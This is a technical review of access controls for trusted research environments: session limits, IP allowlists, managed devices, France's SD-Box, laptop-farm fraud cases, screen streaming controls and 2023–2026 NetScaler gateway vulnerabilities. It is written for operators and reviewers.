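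Variation in how long keystrokes take to reach the server distorts the typing pattern it records. Suppose a researcher presses two keys 100 milliseconds apart. If the first keystroke takes 30 milliseconds to reach the server and the second takes 80, the server records a gap of 150 milliseconds. A constant delay would not distort the pattern, because it would shift both keystrokes equally.

*Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern* measured this effect with the Euclidean distance, a standard measure of how far two sets of numbers differ. If the profile contains the gaps p₁, p₂, … pₙ and the new sample contains x₁, x₂, … xₙ, the distance is

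d = √[(x₁ − p₁)² + (x₂ − p₂)² + … + (xₙ − pₙ)²].

A small distance suggests the same typist. In the experiments, varying delays from network congestion changed the distance substantially. Other activity in the remote desktop had the same effect, because the software did not give keystrokes priority. The study concludes that typing checks suit a single login better than continuous use.

Newer methods of identifying users by their typing may work better over remote connections. *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks* compares three new classifiers with 17 existing ones on typing data sent over a network. But the tests used a local network, where delays usually vary less than on a home connection.

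Even without network delays, frequent checks produce many false alarms. Suppose a check wrongly rejects the right person 5% of the time. One check per login would cause a false alarm about once in 20 logins. A check every ten minutes over an eight-hour day means 48 checks and, on average, 2.4 false alarms. If the errors are independent, the user has only a 9% chance (0.95⁴⁸) of getting through the day without one. An operator could require several failures before acting, but that would give a borrower more time.

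### Repeated logins and short sessions

A simpler measure is to make the researcher log in again, mainly to confirm that she has not walked away from an open screen. NIST distinguishes an overall limit, which ends a session after a fixed time even if she is still working, from an inactivity limit, which ends it after a period of inactivity.

At AAL2, NIST recommends an overall limit of at most 24 hours and an inactivity limit of at most one hour. At AAL3, the overall limit must not exceed 12 hours, and the inactivity limit should be 15 minutes or less. An earlier edition of the rules, preserved in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Authenticator Assurance Levels*, set stricter AAL2 limits of 12 hours overall and 30 minutes of inactivity.

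Short sessions make lending an account less convenient. A lender may tire of sending a code every morning to a borrower in another city, though two colleagues who share an office will hardly notice the extra step. A hardware key makes remote lending harder still, because the lender has to give up the key or take part in every login.

The overall limit also restricts how long a thief can use a stolen session token. The inactivity limit is less effective because the thief can keep the session active. After an inactivity timeout at AAL2, a service may let the user back in with only the existing token and a password, and a relay attack captures both. AAL3 removes this weakness by requiring a full login after each timeout.

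Inactivity limits interrupt researchers' work. With a 15-minute limit, a researcher who spends 20 minutes reading an article must get out her key again. NIST warns that constantly demanding credentials encourages workarounds, such as storing a PIN to avoid typing it. Operators can reduce the disruption by disconnecting the screen but leaving the analysis running, so that she loses no work.

Staff can also look for unusual sessions, such as one account active in two cities at the same time. NIST allows this monitoring but requires an assessment of its effect on privacy. The monitoring will miss someone who borrows an account and uses it from the account holder's usual computer at the usual hours. To catch that, an operator still depends on the account holder's honesty or on a colleague reporting the sharing.

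### What a reviewer should ask to see

A statement that a service "uses MFA" leaves most of these matters open. A reviewer should ask for:

- A list of every login method that the gateway accepts, including fallbacks and the methods open to system managers.
- A demonstration in which a user says she has lost her key. The reviewer can see what proof the helpdesk demands before it registers a new one.
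- The session limits in the gateway's actual settings, and a test of whether a token copied to a second computer still works.
- The current members of one project's security group, checked against the people approved for the project.
- The usual waiting time for a new user, since long delays encourage lending.
- The session records for a few accounts, and an account of what staff did the last time they suspected that someone was sharing a login.
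- For any biometric or typing check, the error rates among the service's own users on their normal connections, the alternative for people who cannot use it, and the date when the service deletes the data.

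## Restricting the network and the device

A service can use an IP allowlist to refuse connections from unfamiliar networks and a managed device rule to refuse unfamiliar computers. An attacker who has a researcher's password and a working login code may therefore still fail to reach the gateway. Some services supply the computer themselves.

### How an IP allowlist works

Every connection over the internet carries an IP address, which tells the server where to send its replies. A firewall in front of the gateway checks this address against the allowlist. If the address isn't on the list, the firewall drops the connection before the login page loads, so the user can't try a password. The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing security configuration* describes a gateway that accepts connections only from approved addresses.

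An attacker gains little by forging an approved IP address, because the gateway would send its replies to the real holder of that address and the attacker would never see the login page. The attacker needs a machine whose traffic really comes from an approved address.

Operators usually list ranges of IP addresses instead of single addresses. An IPv4 address consists of 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash in a range is how many leading digits all its addresses share. For example, 198.18.0.0/16 runs from 198.18.0.0 to 198.18.255.255. The first 16 digits are fixed and the other 16 can vary, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 addresses. In a /28 range, only four digits can vary, which gives 2⁴ = 16 addresses.

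Even if the operator allows a university's entire /16 range, only one in 65,536 IPv4 addresses can connect. This blocks nearly all the machines that criminals use to scan the internet for weak servers. The Alan Turing Institute warns that a gateway open to every address faces more attacks. Many of these attacks are untargeted, but they can slow the service down.

The /16 range reveals much less about the person connecting. If 30,000 staff, students and visitors can use the university's network and 30 of them are approved to use the TRE, only one in a thousand has a reason to connect to the gateway. The Alan Turing Institute admits that researchers with no right to enter the Data Safe Haven can generally use the networks on its own Tier 2 list, and that people who are not researchers may be able to use them too. Arenas and colleagues compare an institutional network of this kind to guest access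 such as eduroam, a shared service that lets members of one university get online at another.

Suppose the operator lists only a /28 range, which belongs to one research office. The office's network accepts a dozen managed computers, and only approved people have a key to the office. A connection from this range shows that someone is using one of those computers, but the gateway still needs a login to identify that person.

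Routers commonly let many devices share one public address, so the number of addresses on an allowlist does not by itself show how many devices can use them. Hundreds of customers in a café may all appear to come from the same address, and a /28 range could serve an entire campus. Someone judging an allowlist should therefore ask who can join the network behind each entry and what they have to do to join it.

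### Choosing which addresses to list

An operator has four main options, which differ in what they show and how much work they create.

| Entry on the list | What a connection shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A whole institution's range | The person can get onto the institution's network, perhaps as a guest | Very little |
| A small restricted network | The person is using a computer that this network accepts, usually in a known building | The institution must run a separate network, and researchers must travel to it |
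| A fixed home address | The person is using one household's internet connection | The operator must maintain an entry for each researcher |
| An institution's VPN | The person has a working VPN login, and could be anywhere | The institution must manage VPN accounts and protect the VPN server |

Arenas and colleagues designed their restricted network to enforce rules about the rooms researchers work in. The network is available only in certain physical spaces, and the firewall accepts only its addresses, so a researcher has to be in one of those spaces to connect. They would not allow anyone to join it through a VPN, because a researcher's address would then no longer show where she is. They do allow partner institutions to link their restricted networks, so that a researcher can work while visiting a collaborator.

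The Institute's current rules are harder to reconcile, because its security configuration still ties the Tier 3 addresses to particular research spaces, but the Institute also accepts a researcher's home as a suitable space. A researcher working from home presumably connects through a VPN. If so, the firewall no longer enforces the rule about rooms, and the Institute has to trust her to follow it.

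Listing home IP addresses is awkward in practice. Many broadband companies change a customer's address from time to time, and some put many customers behind one address. A researcher may have to pay extra for an address that stays the same. Even then, the entry covers every device on her Wi-Fi, including guests' devices and any that are infected.

A VPN avoids the problem of changing addresses. The researcher's traffic passes through her university's VPN server, so it reaches the gateway from the university's address. This works only if the VPN carries her traffic to the gateway. To save capacity, many institutions send only traffic for their own systems through the VPN. Her connection would then come from her home address, and the gateway would reject it.

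The university can give approved researchers their own pool of VPN addresses. The operator then allowlists that pool, perhaps a /28 range, instead of all 65,536 of the university's addresses, so a student with an ordinary VPN account cannot reach the gateway. At the Alan Turing Institute, a researcher's device must authenticate to the Institute's VPN to reach a Tier 2 environment. The Institute says system managers use a separate management VPN to reach the machines that run the Data Safe Haven.

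### How allowlists fail

An attacker who controls a computer inside an approved address range can open the gateway's login page. Large ranges make this likely. If malicious software has infected one computer in every thousand, a campus with 20,000 computers would have about 20 infected ones. An office with 12 computers would have about a 1.2% chance of having any (1 − 0.999¹²), if infections are independent. The attacker still needs a researcher's login, but if the infected computer is the researcher's, he can wait for her to log in.

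A stolen VPN login has the same effect and does not require an infected machine. An allowlist normally helps against a fake login page, because the attacker's relay server connects from an address outside the list. But the attacker can also set up a fake page for the university's VPN, and can get through both the VPN and the gateway this way if both accept codes that a user can read out or type into the wrong page. The VPN therefore needs a phishing-resistant second factor as much as the gateway does.

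The VPN server is also exposed to the whole internet so that researchers can reach it from anywhere. A flaw in its software may let an attacker in without a login. The allowlist protects the gateway from such attacks by moving the exposed login to the VPN server, so it helps only if the university updates that server promptly.

Stale entries are addresses that stay on the list after they are no longer needed, for example because a partnership has ended, a researcher has moved house or a university has given up a rented server. The next holder of the address can then reach the gateway. Lists tend to grow because a missing entry prompts an immediate complaint, while one that an operator forgets to delete causes no visible problem.

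The Alan Turing Institute's procedure for receiving data suggests a remedy. An organisation that wants to upload a dataset must first tell the Institute which network addresses it will use. The Institute opens the upload area only to a limited range of addresses and sends the organisation a token that expires. The token allows uploads but not downloads, so someone who steals it cannot read the data. Arenas and colleagues wanted software to set the matching firewall rules automatically for the duration of the upload. An operator could handle researchers' addresses in the same way, giving each allowed address an owner and an end date.

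If a system manager mistypes /16 as /6, the firewall accepts about 67 million addresses. Every approved researcher can still log in as usual, so the mistake may go unnoticed. A reviewer can find it by reading the address list in the firewall itself or by trying to open the login page from an ordinary mobile phone connection.

### What a managed device adds

An allowlist does not check the condition of the researcher's computer. The managed devices that the Alan Turing Institute requires at Tier 3 address this because they run anti-virus software, receive regular updates and deny the researcher administrator rights.

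Removing a researcher's administrator rights limits the damage from a malicious download, because a program normally runs with the rights of the person who opened it. If she opens an infected attachment, the malware cannot easily change the operating system or switch off the anti-virus software. It may still be able to read her files and, on many computers, record her screen and keystrokes. Enforced updates close known flaws that the owner of a personal laptop might leave open for months, but they do not help against flaws that the manufacturer has yet to fix.

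Arenas and colleagues say that control over researchers' computers is one of the most controversial issues for a research organisation. Scientists and programmers spend their working lives on these machines and resent losing control of them. Arenas and colleagues therefore propose a managed device with fairly generous permissions. Researchers can install packages for standard programming languages, compile and run their own programs, and have administrator rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the laptop.

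Some researchers need full control of the real machine, for example to write software that works directly with the hardware. Arenas and colleagues would give them an "open device" with administrator rights and bar it from Tiers 3 and 4. A researcher might have a managed desktop computer for sensitive projects and an open laptop for everything else, if the institution can afford both.

If the researcher can install packages freely, a malicious package that she installs for another project will run with the same rights as the browser in which she opens patient records. The operator can reduce this risk by allowing only approved programs, but each restriction makes the laptop less useful for other research and closer to the single-purpose machine that Arenas and colleagues consider a waste of money.

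### Checking the device at login

A rule that requires managed devices is hard to enforce unless the service can recognise them. One way to do this is with a device certificate, a digital document that identifies a particular computer. The organisation that manages the researcher's laptop issues the certificate and stores a matching private key on the machine, ideally in a security chip that prevents the key from being copied. The laptop signs each login with this key, much as a hardware key does, so a thief who has the researcher's password cannot log in from his own computer. But if the private key is stored in an ordinary file, the thief may be able to copy it.

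A certificate proves which computer is connecting but not whether it is safe. A health check examines the computer's condition, such as whether its disk is encrypted and the latest updates are installed, and the server refuses a computer that fails. Software on the computer usually reports the results, so an attacker who fully controls the computer can falsify them. Some computers can use their security chip to sign a record of the software they loaded at start-up, which makes a false report harder to produce.

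The Turing Institute enforces the rule through its network. Its restricted network accepts only managed devices, and the Tier 3 gateway accepts connections only from that network or a partner's equivalent. Because the gateway does not have to examine the laptop, users can connect with an ordinary browser, and each partner can choose how to recognise its own devices.

However, the gateway checks only the connection's address, so if a partner's network mistakenly accepts a personal laptop, the gateway treats it like any other approved connection. The Alan Turing Institute requires partners to restrict their networks to devices they manage, but this requirement does not show that the restrictions work. A reviewer can test a partner's restriction by trying to join its network with an unmanaged laptop.

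### Using a personal device

For less sensitive data, a service may let researchers use their own computers. The University of California, Santa Barbara's *Secure Compute Research Environment User Guide* says any up-to-date browser will work if it supports HTML5, the current standard for web pages. Researchers should connect only from a "trusted device", which they physically control and keep updated. The university strongly discourages using airport computer terminals and computers belonging to friends or colleagues, because these may contain keyloggers, which record what a person types.

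This arrangement costs the service almost nothing, and a researcher can start work as soon as she has an account. But the university relies on her to judge whether her own laptop is safe, and she may not notice software that monitors her session after she logs in.

Device ownership also affects investigations. After a suspected breach, an employer can examine a laptop it owns, but a service may have no right to examine a researcher's personal computer, or may have to wait for her consent while evidence disappears.

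### The French SD-Box

France's Secure Data Access Centre (CASD) does not rely on the researcher's computer. CASD's *SD-Box* explains that the centre visited similar services elsewhere in Europe before choosing a design. It wanted a high level of security, easy installation and automatic maintenance, with little effect on the host institution's systems. It quickly rejected software for researchers' existing computers as unsafe, invasive and expensive. It also wanted biometric card readers, which it expected to be very difficult to support on many kinds of computer under different IT departments.

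CASD instead built a small terminal, the SD-Box, and places it at institutions that sign a contract. The host provides electricity, an internet connection, a screen, a keyboard and a mouse. A session then works as follows:

1. The box stays on day and night and keeps a permanent connection to CASD. It installs its own security updates.
2. The researcher checks that the box is online, inserts her smartcard and places her finger on the reader. The box asks for the fingerprint twice.
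3. The box connects her to her project's server. CASD's *Infrastructure* explains that each project has its own server and that all processing takes place on CASD's premises.
4. When she finishes, she closes the session and removes her card, and another approved user can take over the box. Her session stays active on the server, and she can return to it from any SD-Box.

CASD also restricts the box by IP allowlist, so the host must send CASD a form giving the public address or range from which the box will connect. Without this form, the box displays an error and cannot reach the central system. The host's firewall needs to allow only one kind of outgoing connection, to at least one of four CASD addresses, which makes the box easier for a cautious IT department to accept.

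Each researcher must attend an enrolment session to get her card. CASD's *User Guide* states that the centre cannot pay her travel costs and that she must enrol again after four years. She must not lend the card to anyone, and the fingerprint check makes this rule harder to break. The French data protection authority approved the use of fingerprints in 2014.

A dedicated terminal can work on a national scale. In 2024, CASD had 1,311 boxes in service, up from 652 in 2020, with 1,918 active user accounts and 720 projects. By May 2025 it had 1,956 active accounts and offered 655 data sources, according to CASD (2025). In 2024 there were about three accounts for every two boxes, so sharing reduced the number of boxes needed by only about a third compared with one per account.

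Researchers must also travel to wherever their institution keeps the box, which may be much less convenient than a managed laptop for those who mostly work from home. But they can keep full control of their own computers, since they do not use them for the confidential data.

### Testing one layer at a time

CASD's *Certifications & Security* describes audits in which security specialists attack the system in four stages:

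- The auditor knows CASD's network address but connects from an address that is not on the allowlist.
- The auditor connects from an approved address.
- The auditor also has an SD-Box, and tries to take control of it, read its hard drive or start it from a USB device.
- The auditor also has a smartcard and a test account, like a dishonest researcher. He tries to take out a file, open another project's data or impersonate another user.

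This sequence of tests shows how much protection remains when a control fails. For instance, if an auditor can get in as soon as he has an approved address, the service relies too heavily on its allowlist. CASD reports four successful audits by companies certified by France's national cybersecurity agency, but does not say what weaknesses the auditors found. Other operators could order a similar series of tests, with a managed laptop in place of the SD-Box.

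### When someone else operates the managed device

Device checks can establish that a laptop is genuine, but not that its user is sitting in front of it. Someone thousands of miles away can operate a laptop that is in an approved country, with its updates installed and a valid certificate. US prosecutors have brought a series of cases in which this happened.

In these cases, North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at US companies. The companies sent laptops to what they believed were their new employees' homes. Accomplices there kept the laptops running so that the workers could use them from abroad and appear to be in the United States. Investigators call such a home a "laptop farm".

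The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026) covers the case of Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, whose group used at least 80 stolen identities. Kejia Wang supervised at least five people who together hosted hundreds of company computers. Three weeks later, the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* announced the sentences of Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince in separate cases, which the department described as the seventh and eighth such sentences in five months.

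Another host, Christina Chapman, kept more than 90 laptops (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*). She was sentenced in July 2025 (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025).

| Defendants | US companies affected | Money the scheme raised | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | More than 300 | More than $17 million | 102 months |
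| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months |
| Knoot and Prince, combined | Nearly 70 | More than $1.2 million | 18 months each |

The same company may appear in more than one case, so adding the figures together could count it more than once. The figures also cover only schemes that investigators discovered. In June 2025 the Justice Department reported searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that officers raided more than 40 homes in Texas in September 2026 and seized 187 laptops and other devices.

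Most of these workers wanted salaries, but some also took data. One company in the Wang case was a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. Someone overseas had unauthorised access to the company's laptop and files for about ten weeks in early 2024. The Justice Department says the stolen data included technical information under US arms export controls.

The payments to the hosts were small. Knoot hosted laptops for about a year and received $15,100, while the companies spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems. Prince received $89,000 over about four years, according to the Justice Department. An attacker who wanted a valuable dataset, or the weights of a leading AI model, could afford to pay an accomplice far more.

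These companies hired people under false names, which would be harder to do at a TRE because it usually knows the researcher through her institution and has trained her. But an approved researcher could host the laptop for someone else under her own name and help with the login each morning. CASD's audits test whether an intruder can impersonate a user, but no stage specifically involves a user who wants to help the intruder.

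Operators can make this harder by blocking unapproved programs on managed laptops and alerting staff when someone tries to install one. They cannot rely on software alone, because the host physically has the laptop. Handing over the laptop in person and checking the researcher's identity would have stopped many of the frauds against employers, but would not stop a real researcher who has agreed to take part.

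Controlling the room gives better evidence of who is at the keyboard. If a restricted network exists only in a staffed building, colleagues may notice a computer that seems to work by itself. *Secure data access Services*, from Britain's SafePod Network, describes the network's standardised secure rooms and door controls for data access. A service that lets people work from home loses this evidence, even if it requires a managed laptop and a VPN.

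The SD-Box has a similar limitation. Because the host supplies the screen, keyboard and mouse, CASD cannot rule out remote operation by securing the box alone. CASD (2026) announced visits to host institutions to check where each box stands, whether anyone has tampered with it and which way its screen faces. Such visits can find problems that no check at login would detect, but they take a lot of staff time. To inspect 1,311 boxes once a year, CASD would have to check about five every working day.

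## Streaming the screen and protecting the gateway

Device checks and inspections make it less likely that an attacker controls the researcher's computer, but they cannot rule it out. Screen streaming limits what such an attacker can take, because the computer receives pictures of the data instead of the files.

### How the picture reaches the researcher

Microsoft's *Remote Desktop Protocol (RDP) bandwidth requirements* explains how streaming works in RDP, the protocol built into Windows. When the researcher scrolls through her table of 5,000 patients, the session goes through these steps:

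1. Her laptop sends the scroll to the server as a short message. Most keystrokes and mouse movements take less than 100 bytes.
2. The program on the virtual desktop moves the table, and the server redraws the desktop in its own memory.
3. The server picks out the parts of the image that have changed.
4. It compresses those parts, with different methods for different kinds of content, such as text and video.
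5. Her laptop unpacks the pieces and updates the screen.

If nothing on the screen changes, the server sends almost nothing. It also stops sending pictures while she has the session window minimised.

Without these savings, streaming would be impractical on most home connections. A common screen has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, and each pixel takes four bytes, or 32 bits. At 30 images a second, the uncompressed pictures would need

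1,920 × 1,080 × 32 × 30 ≈ 2 billion bits per second.

Microsoft gives only 237 million bits per second for this case, apparently because it has confused bytes with bits.

The table shows Microsoft's typical rates for one screen of this size. Kbps means thousands of bits per second, and Mbps means millions. The second mode uses H.264, a common method of compressing video.

| Activity | Default mode | H.264 mode |
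|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.3 Kbps | 0.3 Kbps |
| Working in Word | 100–150 Kbps | 200–300 Kbps |
| Working in Excel | 150–200 Kbps | 400–500 Kbps |
| Working in PowerPoint | 4–4.5 Mbps | 1.6–1.8 Mbps |
| Browsing web pages with many images | 6–6.5 Mbps | 0.9–1 Mbps |
| Video on half the screen | 8.5–9.5 Mbps | 2.5–2.8 Mbps |
| Full-screen video | 7.5–8.5 Mbps | 2.5–3.1 Mbps |

In the default mode, full-screen video needs at least 50 times as much bandwidth as word processing. H.264 reduces the bandwidth needed for video but roughly doubles it for text. For planning, Microsoft recommends 5 Mbps for a screen of this size at 30 images a second, and 15 Mbps for a 4K screen, which has four times as many pixels. Citrix's *Design Decision* also gives estimates but warns that no single figure is right, because bandwidth use depends on what people do.

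These rates give staff a rough idea of normal use. A high rate justifies a closer look but does not prove a leak. A session that sends 8 Mbps all night does not look like spreadsheet editing, but a researcher rotating a three-dimensional brain scan may produce similar traffic.

RDP has no fixed bandwidth limit. It measures the connection and uses the full bandwidth when nothing else needs it. An administrator can limit outgoing traffic, but Microsoft does not support this limit for "reverse connect" sessions, in which the desktop server connects out to Microsoft's gateway. An operator who wants to limit bandwidth for security therefore needs to check that the limit covers the route researchers use.

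### Full clients and browser gateways

A service can deliver the virtual desktop through a full client, a program that the researcher installs on her laptop. Microsoft, Citrix and Omnissa (which took over the Horizon product from VMware) each supply one.

A browser gateway lets a researcher connect without installing any software on her computer. Apache Guacamole, a free and open-source example, runs on a server between the researcher and the virtual desktop. It opens an RDP connection to the desktop, converts the picture for display in a web page, and passes her keystrokes back. The large vendors also offer browser versions of their clients, so an operator who buys Citrix or Horizon still has to decide whether to allow access through the browser, the installed client, or both.

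| | Full client | Browser gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the laptop | The vendor's program, which needs its own updates | An ordinary browser |
| Picture | Better for video, detailed images and several monitors | Usually good enough for office work and statistics |
| Extra channels | Many, including drives, printers, USB devices and smartcards | Fewer, mainly clipboard, file transfer, printing and sound |
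| Screenshot blocking | Possible on some operating systems | Requires control over the browser as well |
| Exposure if an attacker controls the gateway | Depends on whether the gateway decrypts the session or only relays it | The attacker can see screens and keystrokes, because the gateway converts them |

A browser gateway is simpler for a national service whose users have many kinds of computers. A full client makes more sense if the operator manages the laptops and wants to control them during the session, or if researchers work with medical scans.

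### Switching off the other channels

Vendors designed remote desktops to feel like local computers, so the common protocols can carry much more than screen images. They let a user print at home or copy text into a local email, for example. RDP has separate virtual channels for graphics, input, devices and printing, and other companies can add their own channels. "Pixel-only" access is therefore usually an ordinary remote desktop with features such as printing and copying turned off, and an administrator can turn them back on by changing a few settings.

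Microsoft gives the example of someone who works with text for most of a session and then prints a 200-page document on a local printer. This is routine in an office, but in a TRE it would send out 200 pages of confidential material without going through the airlock.

RDP combines its channels, including the screen image and print jobs, into one connection that is normally encrypted, so a firewall cannot easily block printing while allowing the screen image through. The operator has to close the unwanted channels on the virtual desktop or the gateway. A setting on the researcher's laptop is weaker because a modified client could ignore it. LSC-SDE, a research environment that uses Guacamole, disables the clipboard entirely for these connections.

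Features that save bandwidth can also move data off the server. Citrix reports that Browser Content Redirection reduces session traffic. With this feature, the researcher's own device renders a web page instead of the remote browser, so the device receives the page itself and not a picture of it. Many analysis tools, including Jupyter, run as web pages. If an administrator turned on redirection for one of them, the device could receive patient records as text.

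### What streaming prevents

If the researcher leaves her laptop on a train, whoever finds it does not get the patient table, because the file was never on the laptop. The laptop may still hold fragments of what she saw, however. RDP keeps pieces of earlier screens on the device to avoid sending them again, and some clients save this cache to disk, where it remains after the session ends. The operator can turn off the saved cache on managed laptops.

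Streaming also makes bulk copying harder for malware. Data-stealing programs typically search a computer for files to upload, but they would not find the patient table on the researcher's laptop. The attacker would have to record the screen while she works, or take over her session and page through the records. This is slower than copying a file and leaves more traces in the session logs, but it could still expose a small table.

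Streaming does not stop a researcher from reading a record and remembering it, writing it down or photographing the screen. If her window shows 40 rows at a time, the whole table takes 125 photographs, or about ten and a half minutes at one every five seconds. Text-recognition software could then turn the photographs back into a table. The session records would show a user scrolling through a dataset she has permission to see.

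Because phone bans are hard to enforce in a home, operators should also limit what a photograph reveals. If the project needs only age bands and drug names, the service can remove exact ages and admission dates before the researcher opens the table. This reduces the harm from every kind of leak, including those that no technical control would catch.

### Screenshot blocking and watermarks

Some full clients can stop other programs on the laptop from copying the picture. The client marks its window as protected, and when a screenshot tool requests an image of the screen from the operating system, that window comes out blank. Microsoft's design for secure research environments lists the ability to "limit" screen captures as an advantage of Azure Virtual Desktop over Azure Bastion, another of its remote access products. Microsoft does not claim that an operator can prevent captures entirely.

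Screenshot blocking takes effect on the researcher's device, where the operator has the least control. It does not stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, and a recorder attached to the video cable may also get a clear picture. If the client runs inside a virtual machine on the laptop, a program outside that machine may be able to capture the window. Malware that controls the operating system may be able to disable the blocking. The service must also refuse clients that cannot block screenshots, or a user can switch to one.

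Screenshot blocking inconveniences honest users. It generally blanks the window in video calls too, so a researcher cannot show a puzzling result to a colleague on the same project or an error message to the helpdesk. She may photograph the error with her phone instead, a habit the operator wants to discourage.

A watermark adds identifying information to the screen image, such as the researcher's username and the time, or a code that staff can look up in the session records. If a photograph of the screen later appears online, the watermark can show which account it came from. The researcher can avoid this by cropping or editing the photograph, retyping the figures, or extracting the text with software.

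| Measure | Where it takes effect | What it misses | Prevents or traces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot blocking | The researcher's device | Cameras, video recorders, malware with full control of the device | Prevents some copying |
| Watermark drawn by the server | The virtual desktop | Notes, retyped figures, edited photographs | Traces some leaks |
| Watermark added by the client | The researcher's device | The same, plus copies made with a modified client | Traces fewer leaks |

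Like the session records, a watermark identifies the account holder even if someone else was using the account. Watermarks probably work best at deterring people with careers to protect, and they will not deter an intruder using another person's account.

Screenshot blocking is worth turning on for managed laptops that handle sensitive data, because it stops casual copying and screen capture by simple malware at little expense. An operator should not relax the rules on rooms or phones because screenshots are blocked.

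### The gateway as a target

The controls on the streamed picture are designed for sessions used by approved researchers. The gateway checks who is connecting, and because researchers have to reach it from outside, attackers often can too. An operator cannot rely on secrecy to protect it. Arenas and colleagues argue that research institutions have to be open about the data they hold, and should therefore assume that adversaries know how they secure it. Companies also scan the internet and list the gateways they find.

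Citrix NetScaler is a widely used gateway with a long public record of attacks. Companies and public bodies use it to check logins and relay virtual desktops. UK data services have also relied on Citrix technology. In 2019, Arenas and colleagues described SecureLab as using a Citrix VPN. Attackers and researchers have more reason to study a product that thousands of organisations use, so NetScaler's record does not show that less common gateways are safer.

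### How a stolen token makes MFA irrelevant

In 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in the NetScaler gateway known as Citrix Bleed (CVE-2023-4966). The gateway keeps session tokens in memory to identify users who have already logged in. The flaw let outsiders read pieces of that memory without logging in. If a piece contained a valid token, an outsider could use it to take over the user's session.

A hardware key does not stop this attack, because it protects the exchange that produces the token, and the researcher has already completed that exchange. *#StopRansomware*, a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and other agencies, confirms that the attackers needed no username, password or second factor.

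The advisory dates the first known attacks to August 2023. Citrix released a fix on 10 October, according to CISA's *Guidance for Addressing Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Vulnerability CVE-2023-4966, Citrix Bleed*. Attackers could therefore exploit the flaw for at least 40 days before operators could patch it. Citrix confirmed the attacks on 17 October, and CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the next day. Operators who waited for either announcement before patching left their gateways exposed for at least another week.

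Criminals using the LockBit ransomware exploited the flaw to get into Boeing Distribution, a parts business whose systems are separate from the rest of Boeing. CISA says attackers who took over a session could then collect passwords, move to other machines and reach more data. Other organisations reported similar attacks, but the advisory does not name them.

NetScaler has had several more flaws of the same type. One is CVE-2025-5777, nicknamed CitrixBleed2, which the public flaw database GCVE rates 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GCVE also records that malware has used the flaw and that internet sensors were still detecting attempts to exploit it in 2026. Help Net Security's *Critical NetScaler ADC, Gateway flaw may soon be exploited (CVE-2026-3055)* (2026) reported that Citrix fixed another flaw in March 2026, CVE-2026-3055, which could expose the tokens of active sessions.

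The same March update fixed CVE-2026-4368, which could mix up two users' sessions. This is a particular problem for a TRE, because a researcher could see another project's data without meaning to.

Attackers can also steal tokens from the researcher's laptop. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, describes an analysis of data stolen by malware that collects passwords and session cookies. The analysis covered 482 large companies and found 5,434 records of AI service accounts, linked to about 1,500 work email addresses. Ankura recommends treating an affected employee's computer as compromised, because a new password does not remove the malware.

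Tying a token to a secret on the researcher's device, as NIST describes, would address much of this problem. If the gateway stores only a public key for checking that secret, an attacker can't use the contents of its memory to imitate the device. The protection is weaker if the attacker controls the device, and it fails if they control the gateway.

### How quickly attackers moved in 2026

An attacker who controls the gateway does not need to steal tokens one at a time. Arghire (2026) reported in *Critical NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* that attackers had been using a flaw to bypass the NetScaler login since at least 3 September. Two more serious flaws, CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772, emerged later that month. The first let an outsider run commands on a gateway in its default configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally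 for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026). The Dutch cybersecurity agency warned that attackers gained "full control of the gateway" and could reach the network behind it.

The next table compares the date of each fix with the date of the first known attacks. It also draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* for March and iTnews' *NetScaler builds that fixed zero-days carry critical flaw, too* for June and October.

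| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Fix available | First known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-4966 | Steal session tokens | 10 October 2023 | At least 40 days before the fix |
| CVE-2026-3055 | Read memory, possibly including session tokens | 23 March 2026 | 4 days after the fix |
| CVE-2026-8451 | Read memory | 30 June 2026 | About 1 day after the disclosure |
| CVE-2026-88771 and CVE-2026-88772 | Run commands on the gateway | 27 September 2026 | Weeks before the fix |
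| CVE-2026-88779 | Crash the gateway | 3 October 2026 | Before the fix |

Patching within a day or a few days would have helped in March and June, but it could not have prevented the earliest attacks in the other cases. Services that patch once a month would have been exposed in every case.

The September attacks began quietly, but once researchers had published a working demonstration, attackers started scanning the whole internet for unpatched gateways, according to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026). The scanning company Censys counted about 42,000 NetScaler hosts on the internet but could not tell how many were vulnerable. Two days after the fix, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont estimated that fewer than 10% had been updated. He was tracking more than 100 victim organisations.

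Jones (2026), in *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler*, reported that the attacks affected dozens of companies and government agencies in Europe and North America, and that the attackers may have had links to a state and may have been spying on selected targets. The security company Tenable, quoted by Help Net Security, attributed about two-thirds of known attacker activity against NetScaler over seven years to advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, persistent attackers who often work for states) and the rest to ransomware groups. An operator with valuable data should therefore plan for a well-funded attacker who knows about a gateway flaw before the vendor does.

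### Patching and limiting access

An operator needs someone who can patch the gateway at any hour and has permission to interrupt the service. On Saturday 26 September, before Citrix had released anything, security firms and officials phoned organisations and told them to disconnect their servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citrix urges immediate upgrades of NetScaler amid widespread exploitation attempts*. A research service can usually tolerate a weekend offline better than a hospital. The research service's staff should decide in advance who may order a shutdown.

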